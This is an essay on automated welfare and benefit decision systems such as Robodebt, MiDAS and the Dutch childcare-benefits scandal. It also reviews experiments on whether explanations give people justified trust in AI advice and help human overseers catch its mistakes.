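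By that time the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, and in 2020 it agreed to repay the money with A$112 million in interest. Then the Royal Commission uncovered new information, the claimants appealed against the settlement, and the government offered a further A$475 million. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, SBS reports, which is an average of A$3,800 each.

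In the invented benefits office, a successful appeal undoes 80% of the harm from a wrongful decision. But some Robodebt claimants will have waited about ten years for the last of their compensation. The Royal Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. If correction comes that late, or can't help at all, an explanation has almost no value unless it comes before the decision takes effect.

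### What officials knew before the launch

Officials from Human Services explained Robodebt honestly once, before it began, to colleagues at the Department of Social Services in October 2014. These colleagues, who were the experts on benefits law, disliked the idea and asked their lawyers, who advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation.

Human Services also tested the method that year by comparing averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% of the amounts differed. These facts come from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Before the first letter went out, the rule had been explained to people able to recognise that it was faulty, and testing had shown that its results were wrong.

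In January 2015 Social Services objected again, in writing. Human Services responded by redrafting its brief to the minister to leave out averaging and the need for a change in the law. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March didn't mention averaging either, and it stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The Royal Commission concluded that ministers who didn't know the proposal's history were likely to be misled.

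These deletions are good evidence that explanations matter. Removing the word "averaging" from the brief would have had little point if readers were going to ignore the word. One plain sentence about the method might have led a minister to ask whether it was legal, and the answer was already on file.

The Ombudsman was supposed to be a further check. Human Services paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements, and in April Glenn's office decided that the system complied with the law. His staff had confirmed that the software followed its rules and could calculate a debt correctly if people supplied enough information. They were measuring the system against its own standard, like the invented staff who checked the Finnish scores against the points table.

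They had also received a false account of that standard. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation, and that another had intentionally misled Social Services staff preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. The system resumed and ran for over two more years. The department had meanwhile improved its letters by adding a telephone number and giving people more time to reply, but Glenn still thought the letters needed to explain averaging more clearly.

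The designers probably wouldn't have learned anything by writing a launch notice, because the department's own guidelines already warned that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who had worked only part of the year. The main benefit of a public notice would have been to show that warning to people outside the department, whom its managers could not overrule.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a similar combination of explanation and testing. It said departments that automate decisions should explain on their websites, in plain language, how the process works, and should release the business rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended a clear way for people to seek a review, and a public body with the power to audit such systems.

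Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, doubts that reforms of this sort go far enough. He thinks they protect individual rights better than before but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems. The Royal Commission gives him some support, since it described a department under heavy pressure to find savings. An explanation can't remove that pressure, although it can make a bad response to it harder to hide.

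### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency owed the US government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that replaced the staff who had judged whether claimants committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS made fraud findings without human backup, including in cases that dated back to 2007. Government Technology reports that the system falsely accused about 20,000 people of fraud.

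The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit against companies and officials involved in MiDAS, said that when the system found a discrepancy in someone's record, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer arrived within about ten days, it determined that the person had committed fraud. The claimants also alleged that MiDAS spread earnings evenly over a period, as Robodebt did.

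A review made public in December 2016 found that 93% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). At that error rate, an employee who properly checked two randomly chosen findings would have had a 99.5% chance of discovering at least one mistake, even without an explanation of the computer's decisions.

State officials apparently saw no need to investigate. In August 2015, when critics were already describing the harm, officials still said the system saved money and rooted out fraud (Michigan Public, 2015). A sudden rise in fraud findings looks like success to an agency that expects to catch more fraud.

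The appeal results should have been a warning. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes a state audit which found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People who appeal are usually more likely than others to have been wronged, so this didn't prove that the remaining findings were equally bad, but the later review produced almost the same figure.

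Many of the accused never got to appeal. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give people proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time. The auditor also called on the agency to explain more clearly why it was accusing people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

Better letters would have helped people who opened them, but not people whose letters sat in abandoned accounts. A public explanation at launch might have worked better, such as "If you do not answer our questions within ten days, we will find that you committed fraud." Without a client, a payslip or access to the software, an employment lawyer could have objected immediately that failing to answer isn't evidence of intent to deceive. That objection would also have protected people who never checked their accounts.

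Unlike with Robodebt, there is no clear evidence that the designers of MiDAS knew about the fault from the start, so a launch notice might even have prompted them to reconsider. Compensation took just as long. The people affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement, according to the Ford School.

### Care hours in Arkansas and budgets in Idaho

Robodebt and MiDAS used rules simple enough to explain to anyone in a sentence. The rules that Arkansas and Idaho used to ration care for disabled people were harder to judge.

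Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas visited people who needed care at home and used their own judgement to recommend how many hours they should get. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their answers to the nurses' questions, and the group determined the hours. Some people lost a large part of their care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurses didn't know why people's hours had fallen, so they couldn't tell them.

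Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation revealed two errors in the software. It did not properly account for diabetes, and it handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the new method because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it. A lower court struck the method down the following year.

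An adequate public notice would have let lawyers and disability groups object to taking the decision away from nurses. It would probably not have revealed the coding errors, because the designers thought the software took account of cerebral palsy. They would have written that in the notice, and everyone would have believed it. A case explanation listing the conditions the software had counted would have shown Dobbs that cerebral palsy was missing. The designers could also have found the error before launch by scoring two invented patients who were identical except that one had cerebral palsy.

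In 2011, Idaho changed how it calculated care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many people's budgets fell sharply. When they asked why, the state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in January 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and a federal court made the state disclose the formula.

Disclosure helped the people receiving care only through their lawyers' experts, since very few recipients could have assessed a statistical model themselves. The experts found that the state had discarded most of its historical data and built the model from a small set of unreliable records. In March 2016 the court ruled that the budget method was arbitrary and violated the constitutional right to due process, which includes fair notice of the reasons for a cut. The case covered about 4,000 people and had taken more than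 four years to reach that ruling.

If the state had published its formula and the source of its data in 2011, a statistician could have found the same weakness then. But the people affected relied on Medicaid, and few could have hired a statistician, so publication would have prevented the harm only if an advocacy group or a university had taken an interest. The court's remedy included regular testing of the budget method, presumably because one good explanation wouldn't show whether the next year's budgets were adequate.

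### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more childcare benefit than they owed. For years, it demanded a whole year's benefit back over small mistakes, such as a parent not paying her full required share of the childcare costs. This practice, rather than software, caused much of the harm.

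From 2013, the authority used software to help choose whom to investigate. The model gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff checked high-scoring applications without any information about why the model had selected them. Parents who later asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text.

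Lawyers could have objected to the use of nationality as soon as they heard about it, just as a discrimination lawyer could have objected to a notice about the Finnish credit score. The Dutch data-protection authority did object, but not until 2020. Parents were in a poor position to discover the problem. The model only made an investigation more likely and did not refuse their applications, so there was no decision letter in which to explain its part. Even a parent who knew that officials had selected her would have had to compare thousands of files to learn that they were selecting foreign citizens more often.

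Explanation would have helped much less against the repayment rule. The rule was public, and parents could see that the authority wanted everything back because of a small error and that this was harsh. They appealed, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court sided with the authority. The judges had the power to reject the rule but thought the law required it.

In 2017, a senior legal adviser at the tax authority wrote that it had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers didn't act on the advice. The affair became public mainly because the parents' lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament kept pursuing it. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

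As in Australia, someone inside the organisation had clearly explained the fault to people who could have corrected it. The explanation did little good until it reached people who had both the power and a reason to act on it.

### Why Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check

Amsterdam's officials had the childcare scandal in mind when they developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud. They wanted to investigate fewer people, choose them more accurately and avoid discrimination. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in a joint investigation published in June 2025.

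The city did much of what supporters of explanation and supporters of testing both recommend. The model used 15 characteristics, and people could read it directly, so staff could see how much each one added to a score. The designers left out nationality, gender and age. The city documented the model, hired outside reviewers and presented its plans to the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients and advises the city.

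The council heard the explanation and opposed the whole project. Its members objected to treating people who apply for help as suspects, and didn't claim to have found an error. The explanation had reached the right audience, who understood it, but the city went ahead anyway.

Testing had more effect. On past cases, an early version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, even though it didn't use nationality. The designers adjusted the weight they gave to different cases in the training data, and the difference shrank. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned it that November.

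Testing stopped Smart Check. Reading the model wouldn't have been enough, because none of the 15 characteristics was obviously improper and the bias appeared only when the designers counted errors across groups. No single applicant could have found the bias either. The designers knew which groups to compare partly because they had learned from the scandal to look at nationality.

But because the city had publicly explained Smart Check's purpose before the pilot, everyone could see that it had failed. If the city had promised only to find more cases worth investigating, officials could have presented the larger number of flagged applications as progress.

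In 2015, the Australian department behind Robodebt tried the new approach on about 2,600 people before it built the online system. It recorded that 69.6% of the interventions produced a debt, that the average debt was A$2,546 and that only about 2% of people appealed. By the time it wrote up the results, reviewers had finished eight of the appeals and changed the decision in seven, mostly because of small miscalculations. Eight appeals are too few to show much, but the published results didn't measure how many of the other debts were real. The department was counting the debts it found, and a method that creates false debts will do well on that measure, which is roughly how Robodebt got through its pilot.

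## Whether early explanation creates justified confidence

Robodebt's pilot results did not justify confidence, although they might have reassured anyone who heard them at the launch. Supporters of early explanation think that it can instead give people a sound first estimate of how often a system goes wrong, and for whom, and that later trust can build on this estimate.

The invented benefits office could get such an estimate for itself by checking 240 randomly chosen refusals. Passing it on to applicants and caseworkers is a separate problem, because they have to take in what the office tells them and change their minds if their own experience contradicts it.

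### Trust that rises and trust that tracks accuracy

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is the property of the system that would justify that attitude. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, point out that people often trust systems that don't deserve it, and that some people will distrust even the best system. Their survey describes the evidence that explanations increase trust as mixed, although many researchers have assumed that they do. The evidence may be mixed because a good explanation can reveal a fault, which ought to lower trust.

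Appropriate reliance is a better aim than raising trust. It means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Raising trust makes people less likely to ignore good advice but more likely to accept bad advice. Visser and colleagues suggest treating distrust as a separate attitude from trust, since someone can expect a system to be useful and still watch it for mistakes.

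Measuring whether an explanation raises trust doesn't show whether that trust is justified. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 people a video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, a less familiar disease. The chatbot gave one of three kinds of explanation or none. Trust did not differ significantly across these conditions for migraine (p = 0.65), and the difference was marginal for temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). The researchers treated trust as a sign of a good explanation but didn't vary whether the diagnosis was right, so the experiment couldn't show whether any explanation helped people tell a good diagnosis from a bad one.

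To test whether early explanation creates justified confidence, researchers need to know the right answers. They can ask people to estimate the system's accuracy and compare those estimates with the true figure. They can also compare how much people trust the system's right and wrong outputs, or how often people follow each.

These measures can give different results. Suppose software is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two caseworkers each follow it 80 times. The first follows it in exactly the 80 cases it gets right. The second chooses at random, so on average she follows it in 16 of its 20 mistakes and overrules 16 of its correct answers. Both may correctly estimate that the software is 80% accurate, but only the first relies on it appropriately. They could get that estimate from an accuracy figure given at launch. To do as well as the first caseworker, the second would also need some idea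 of which cases the software gets wrong.

### How long a first impression lasts

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether it matters if people see a system's mistakes early or late. They analysed results from 111 people. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

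Each participant reviewed 40 photographs of insects and similar animals. Each photograph came with a name, supposedly chosen by a computer, and a copy of the picture that highlighted the features behind the choice. The name was right for 19 of the 40 photographs (47.5%). Some participants saw all the right names first and others saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs and estimated the system's accuracy at the end.

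The order made no significant difference to novices, who trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, but it made a large difference to people who knew about insects. Those who saw the right names first began with high trust and lowered it as mistakes appeared, and 21 of the 28 described this change afterwards. Those who saw the mistakes first began with low trust and mostly kept it, although the last 19 names were all correct. Only eight of these 27 said their trust had risen, while 11 said they didn't trust the system at all. One of them noticed the improvement but had found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous".

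By the end, every participant had seen the same 40 results, so the same estimate of accuracy was justified for all of them. But among the knowledgeable participants, those who saw the mistakes first gave lower estimates than those who saw them last. First impressions therefore seem to matter, at least to people who can recognise an error.

The novices are more like benefit applicants, who usually can't tell whether a decision is right. The explanations may even have misled them. There was no real classifier, so an entomologist on the research team highlighted the features she would have used herself, even on photographs with the wrong name. The instructions told participants who didn't recognise an insect to look at the explanation, which on those photographs showed sensible features beside a false name. For the purpose of checking a decision, these explanations were plausible but not faithful.

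Every participant also got explanations from the first photograph onwards. The experiment varied when the mistakes appeared, so it can't show what happens when explanations come earlier or later.

The effect of first impressions was less certain in *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024), a field trial that gave 51 ride-hailing and delivery app drivers in four American cities a tool that recommended hours to work and estimated their earnings. Drivers who felt they had earned at least the estimate on their first day trusted the tool more after seven days of use (3.85 versus 3.36 on a five-point scale), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Only 33 drivers finished the week. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said the first day or two had affected their willingness to follow the tool's advice for the rest of the trial.

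Unlike the novices, the drivers could compare each estimate with their own takings. Their trust was about half a point higher when they felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted. This is some evidence that people adjust their trust when they can see results.

More recent work suggests that people often don't adjust their confidence in an AI system, or at least don't say so. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks with help from an AI system. The tasks involved grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then reported, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely they thought the AI was to be right in future.

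The researchers compared these reports with a Bayesian benchmark, a rule for how far a belief ought to move in response to evidence. Someone starts with the belief that the AI is right with probability *p₀* and gives this belief as much weight as *S* observed cases. After *c* correct answers and *f* failures, her belief should be

*p = (S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)*

If she gives her initial estimate of 90% the weight of ten cases, and then sees six correct answers and four failures, she should lower her estimate to 75%.

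On average, participants' reports moved about half as far as the benchmark implied. But 67.3% of reports didn't move at all, and those that did came close to the benchmark. Over the 30 tasks, participants who never changed their answer stayed about 30 percentage points away from the AI's true accuracy, while the others reduced their average error from about 31 points to 21.

Participants who reported the same estimate again may still have changed their beliefs, because they may have rounded their answers or not bothered to move the slider. But if many people do keep their first estimate, its accuracy matters a great deal. Reports also changed slightly more often in the first three trials of each task than later. Both findings support giving people good information early, but only indirectly, because the analysis concerns feedback on results, not explanations.

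### Accuracy figures and ranges

The simplest early explanation is a single accuracy figure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach tested the effect of such figures in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). They found that a model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it, and that seeing how the model performed then changed how closely people followed it.

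How often people follow a model doesn't show whether they believed its stated accuracy. Someone who would be right only half the time alone does better by following even a 60% accurate model, unless she can tell which of its predictions are wrong. She will also sometimes agree with the model when she would have given the same answer without it.

In the drivers' trial, Chen and colleagues tested more informative figures by giving each driver one of four versions of the tool. The basic version showed average earnings for the week and for each hour, and the second showed daily instead of weekly totals. The third added a range from a pessimistic to an optimistic estimate, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The last showed the same range but described what "a driver following this schedule will earn" instead of what "you will earn".

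| Version | Trust before use | Trust during the week | Trust afterwards | Continued reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 0.32 |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 0.60 |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Ranges with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 0.59 |

The trust scores run from 1 to 5 and come from different questions at each stage, so they can be compared within a column but not across a row. The last three columns are adjusted for how drivers' earnings compared with the estimates.

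Before anyone used the tool, drivers who saw ranges with the ordinary wording trusted it significantly more than drivers with the basic version. The researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by drawing attention to possible errors. Ordinary ranges didn't raise trust significantly more than daily averages did, and ranges with cautious wording didn't clearly raise it above the basic version. The advantage of ordinary ranges over the basic version was no longer significant during the week and had disappeared by the end. An early explanation can therefore raise trust at first but have no detectable effect a week later, though the trial had so few drivers that it could have missed a modest one.

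Drivers who saw cautious wording had the lowest trust in the tool during the week, but they were more likely to keep relying on it than drivers with the basic version. Chen and colleagues suggest that realistic expectations may have kept them interested. However, the researchers counted anyone who missed the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool, and drivers may have dropped out for other reasons.

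The tool was fairly accurate by the drivers' own reports. They earned roughly what it predicted on 49% of occasions, more on 23% and less on 28%. Some early trust was therefore reasonable, but the trial doesn't show whether ranges gave drivers a better idea of how often the estimates would be right. Accurate information also made some people trust the tool less. One driver lost trust largely because he thought the pessimistic estimates were too low, although past earnings had fallen below them about one time in ten.

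A launch notice that reads "our software is right 95% of the time" supplies *p₀* for the Bayesian formula but not *S*. If the figure comes from only ten cases, a caseworker who then sees six correct decisions and four mistakes should lower her estimate to 77.5%. If it comes from 240 similar cases, she should lower it only to 93.6%. She needs to know how many cases the office checked before she can tell whether her own experience is a good reason to doubt the notice.

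### Judging a system before it launches

An early explanation may also help people decide whether an organisation should use a system at all. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, asked 43 people without technical training this question about an algorithm for scoring Austrian job-seekers' chances of finding work. Developers had built it for the public employment agency, which never put it into live use.

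Participants first read a mock newspaper article with arguments for and against the system. They voted on whether to introduce it and rated their confidence in their vote and their understanding of the system. They could then consult 36 cards, each with a question and answer about the data, the calculation, how counsellors would use the scores or the reasons for introducing them. Twelve people worked alone and 31 in eight groups, and everyone then voted again.

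Thirteen people changed their vote, seven from yes to no and six from no to yes, so the total in favour fell only from 14 to 13. Twenty people became more confident in their vote and eight became less confident. On a five-point scale, 12 rated their understanding of the system higher than before and 11 rated it lower. Some participants whose rating hadn't changed still said they now understood the system better.

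These results don't show that the extra confidence was justified. Participants rated their confidence in their own vote, not in the system, and there was no agreed right answer to check their votes against. There was also no group that had time to think or talk without seeing the cards.

The discussions give a better idea of when the cards helped. In one group, a participant who had looked at the factors and their weights objected that the model favoured men over women and counted caring duties only for women. Three of the four members switched from yes to no. Another group, all retired people, concentrated on the data cards and paid less attention to the weights. Three of its four members switched from no to yes, and one of them admitted that they hadn't changed their mind but wanted the group to agree.

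Both groups had access to the same information, but only one used the part that revealed the problem. People may not know which card to ask for, so an organisation that wants informed consent to a new system should put such facts where everybody will see them.

One participant, who worked alone and asked for more cards than almost anyone else, switched from yes to no and became much less confident. They said a lot of information was still missing, especially about how hard it would be for counsellors to disagree with the system. This would count as a failure if success meant rising confidence, but it was a sensible response to learning how much was still unknown.

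### When an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

Experiments in which explanations support wrong answers provide the most serious evidence against relying on explanations to build confidence. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI system's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had persuasive explanations written by a language model. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether it came mainly from the explanation, their own knowledge, their trust in AI or something else.

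Participants said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not significant. When participants relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Explanations seem to have done little to help the people who depended on them most tell right answers from wrong ones. On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

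The result is less alarming across all the ratings, where trust was about 0.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Trust was nearly equal only when people said the explanation had decided their rating. The researchers had also removed the least convincing explanations beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how often an honest organisation's explanations would mislead people.

Participants who strongly trusted AI at the start rated wrong answers 4.61 on average and right answers 5.78. Fan and colleagues regard them as especially vulnerable because they trusted wrong answers more than other participants did. Yet the gap between their two ratings was also the largest of any group, so by that measure they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both can be true, because high initial trust can raise a person's ratings of all answers, leading her to accept more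 mistakes even though she notices some difference.

The researchers measured initial trust but didn't try to change it, so the experiment can't show what a reassuring launch notice would do. But it suggests that reassurance alone is risky. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, yet more than 60% of participants reported the same general trust in AI afterwards as before. The published procedure doesn't include telling participants which answers were right, so most of them had little chance to correct a mistaken first impression, much like applicants who receive a single decision.

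### Comparing early and late explanations

None of these experiments gave the same explanation to one group at the start and to another group later, so whatever they show about first impressions, they can't settle whether early explanation works better.

The benefits office could run such a test with new caseworkers. It would choose half at random to read a process explanation before their first case, and give it to the rest after their fiftieth. All would see the same 100 past cases and learn the correct answer after each. At the end, they would estimate how often the software was wrong, both overall and for people without a fixed address. The office would then compare their estimates with the true figures.

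By then, everyone would have had the same information, and only the order would differ. If the early group's estimates were more accurate, that would support the claim that early explanation makes later trust better justified. If the two groups were equally accurate, the office would still have a reason to explain early, because caseworkers in the late group would have handled 50 cases with less information.

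### What an early explanation should contain

Nourani and colleagues recommend telling people about a system's accuracy and known weaknesses when they start to use it. They also suggest showing examples of right and wrong outputs, so that a person's first few cases don't give her a misleading impression by chance. Novices may not recognise the mistakes, so the mistakes need labels and explanations. The researchers haven't tested this advice, but it fits their results.

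For the benefits office, a useful launch notice might read: "We checked 240 refusals at random and found three that were wrong. The true error rate could be as high as about 3%. Two of the mistakes happened because the software treated a one-off payment as regular income. Only five of the 240 refusals involved people without a fixed address, so we don't yet know how reliable the software is for them."

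The notice should then describe one of the mistakes in full, including the payment, the income the software calculated from it, and the correct decision. A caseworker who reads this knows which files to check first. An applicant who has just received compensation for an injury can see that her own refusal might be wrong.

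## Whether explanations help human overseers catch errors

A caseworker who knows which files to check first still has to tell the software's mistakes from its correct decisions, because overruling a correct decision creates a new mistake.

### What an overseer has to add

When decisions are yes-or-no, an overseer improves on the software only if she overrules more wrong decisions than right ones. The four hypothetical overseers below each review the same 100 decisions, of which the software got 90 right and 10 wrong.

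| Overseer | Mistakes corrected (of 10) | Right decisions overturned (of 90) | Right at the end (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Careful | 6 | 3 | 93 |
| Suspicious | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| Overrules one in five at random | 2 | 18 | 74 |

The suspicious overseer is quite good at recognising mistakes, since she overrules 80% of the wrong decisions and only 20% of the right ones. But there are nine times as many right decisions as wrong ones, so she introduces more mistakes than she corrects.

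Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of those that she overrules, and *f* the share of right decisions that she overrules. She makes the process more accurate when

*h × e > f × (1 − e)*

In other words, *h* must be more than *(1 − e) ÷ e* times *f*. If 10% of decisions are wrong, she must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong one as a right one. The figure is 19 for the benefits office's new process, where 5% of refusals are wrongful, and 199 for the settled process, where 0.5% are. Overseers are therefore most likely to be useful when a system is new, whether or not they get explanations.

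This test treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If the office considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as an undeserved grant, the 19 falls to just under four, and a fairly suspicious caseworker is worth having.

### People who kept their own answers

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people online to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered alone, then saw the software's verdict and could change their answers. About half also saw the words that had most influenced the verdict highlighted in the text.

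The software was 86% accurate on such reviews in general, but the researchers picked eight that it got right and eight that it got wrong. People who saw no explanations were right 55.5% of the time before the advice and 53.9% after it. The software was slightly less accurate on these 16 reviews than the people it advised, but Buijsman treats their result as a failure to use a much better system.

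When participants and the software disagreed, participants kept their own answer 72% of the time if they were right and the software was wrong, and 70% of the time if the reverse was true. These similar rates look more like a general preference for their own answers than an ability to recognise bad advice, though Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign of that ability.

Suppose the same people had judged 100 ordinary reviews, with the software right on 86, and had kept their own answers just as often when the software disagreed. They would have been right when the software was wrong on about eight reviews, and would have kept their own answers on six of those. They would have been wrong when the software was right on about 38, and would have kept their own answers on 27 of those. They would have ended up with about 65 right answers, compared with 86 from the software alone.

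The explanations helped people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice, and catching mistakes is the main reason to have an overseer. People who saw the highlighted words accepted correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others (p = 0.05). Their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3% after the advice, while the other group's fell. They rejected wrong advice 69% of the time, no better than the other group.

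People are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so the participants had little knowledge to help them judge the software. A caseworker who knows the grant rules should be better able to catch errors.

### Recruiters who overruled good advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua tested people with more relevant experience. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates who were good enough at maths to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers.

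Some recruiters worked without software. The others got software recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and were told roughly how accurate their system was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each. The results below cover the other 32 applications, exclude the 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and are adjusted for recruiters' characteristics.

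| Recommendations | Followed | Decisions right | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better imperfect system (85% rather than 75% accurate) did worse because they tried less, but his figures support a weaker claim. The one-point difference in accuracy between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The 75% group did better on a score that also took account of recruiters' confidence, but the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The 75% group also spent ten seconds longer on each application than the other recruiters, while the 85% group spent about as long as those with no software.

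A bigger problem is that the recruiters made the better system worse. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, that recruiters using the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. Judging by how often they followed it, in every hundred decisions they must have corrected about eight of its 15 mistakes and overturned about 18 of its 85 right answers. They behaved almost exactly like the suspicious overseer in the invented table, but missed more mistakes. With the 75% system, corrections and new mistakes roughly cancelled out.

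Even the recruiters whose software was always right overruled it about 15% of the time, although Dell'Acqua had told them it was right in more than 99% of cases.

Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two imperfect systems differed in wording as well as accuracy. One had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". It is unclear which difference made the recruiters with the weaker system slow down. He suspects it wasn't the accuracy figure, and another experiment gives some support for this. According to Buijsman, participants in Yin and colleagues' study agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

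### Explanations that increase agreement

The recruiters saw recommendations without reasons. Reasons might have shown them which recommendations to overrule, but most experiments that have tested this are discouraging.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on whether people saw the system's advice as a whole or broken down into parts. But the explanations didn't help people catch mistakes. Participants overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, and the difference was not significant. Breaking the advice down made participants measurably less likely to correct it when it was wrong.

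Appropriate reliance can improve without people getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose software is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. They accept four more right answers and one more wrong one, so their score rises by three points. An office that measured only overall accuracy might wrongly think its caseworkers had become more vigilant.

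Explanations sometimes make overseers worse at catching mistakes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people whose explanations included examples accepted correct advice more often than people who saw only which features had influenced the advice. But they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. The size of that drop is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 24.6%).

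*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld's review of the research, reports that explanations mostly failed to help people rely on AI systems appropriately, and that many studies found explanations made their reliance less appropriate. Only some studies found that a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. Many of the experiments used explanations that show how much each input counted, like the highlighted words in the hotel reviews, and these rarely helped.

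### Reasons that people don't read

An explanation can't help an overseer who doesn't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They analysed the answers of 283 online participants who were asked to predict which university students would drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, saw the software's prediction for each one and could then change their answer. Some got no explanation of the software's predictions, while others got one as highlighting, a bar chart or text. The software was right about 11 of the 15 students.

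To test participants' attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling them to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In all of those cases, the software had agreed with the participant's first answer. Across the study, participants spent 54% as long on their final decision when the software agreed with them as when it didn't.

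The 87% figure probably overstates the problem. The student in question was the easiest of the 15 to judge, and the researchers later decided they had hidden the instruction too well. They also hadn't planned this analysis, because they had assumed people would read the explanations.

Still, the pattern is worrying for oversight, because an overseer is least likely to look into an error when she would have made it herself. If the software wrongly counts a one-off payment as regular income and the caseworker does the same, a letter giving that income as the reason for refusal will only confirm what she already thinks.

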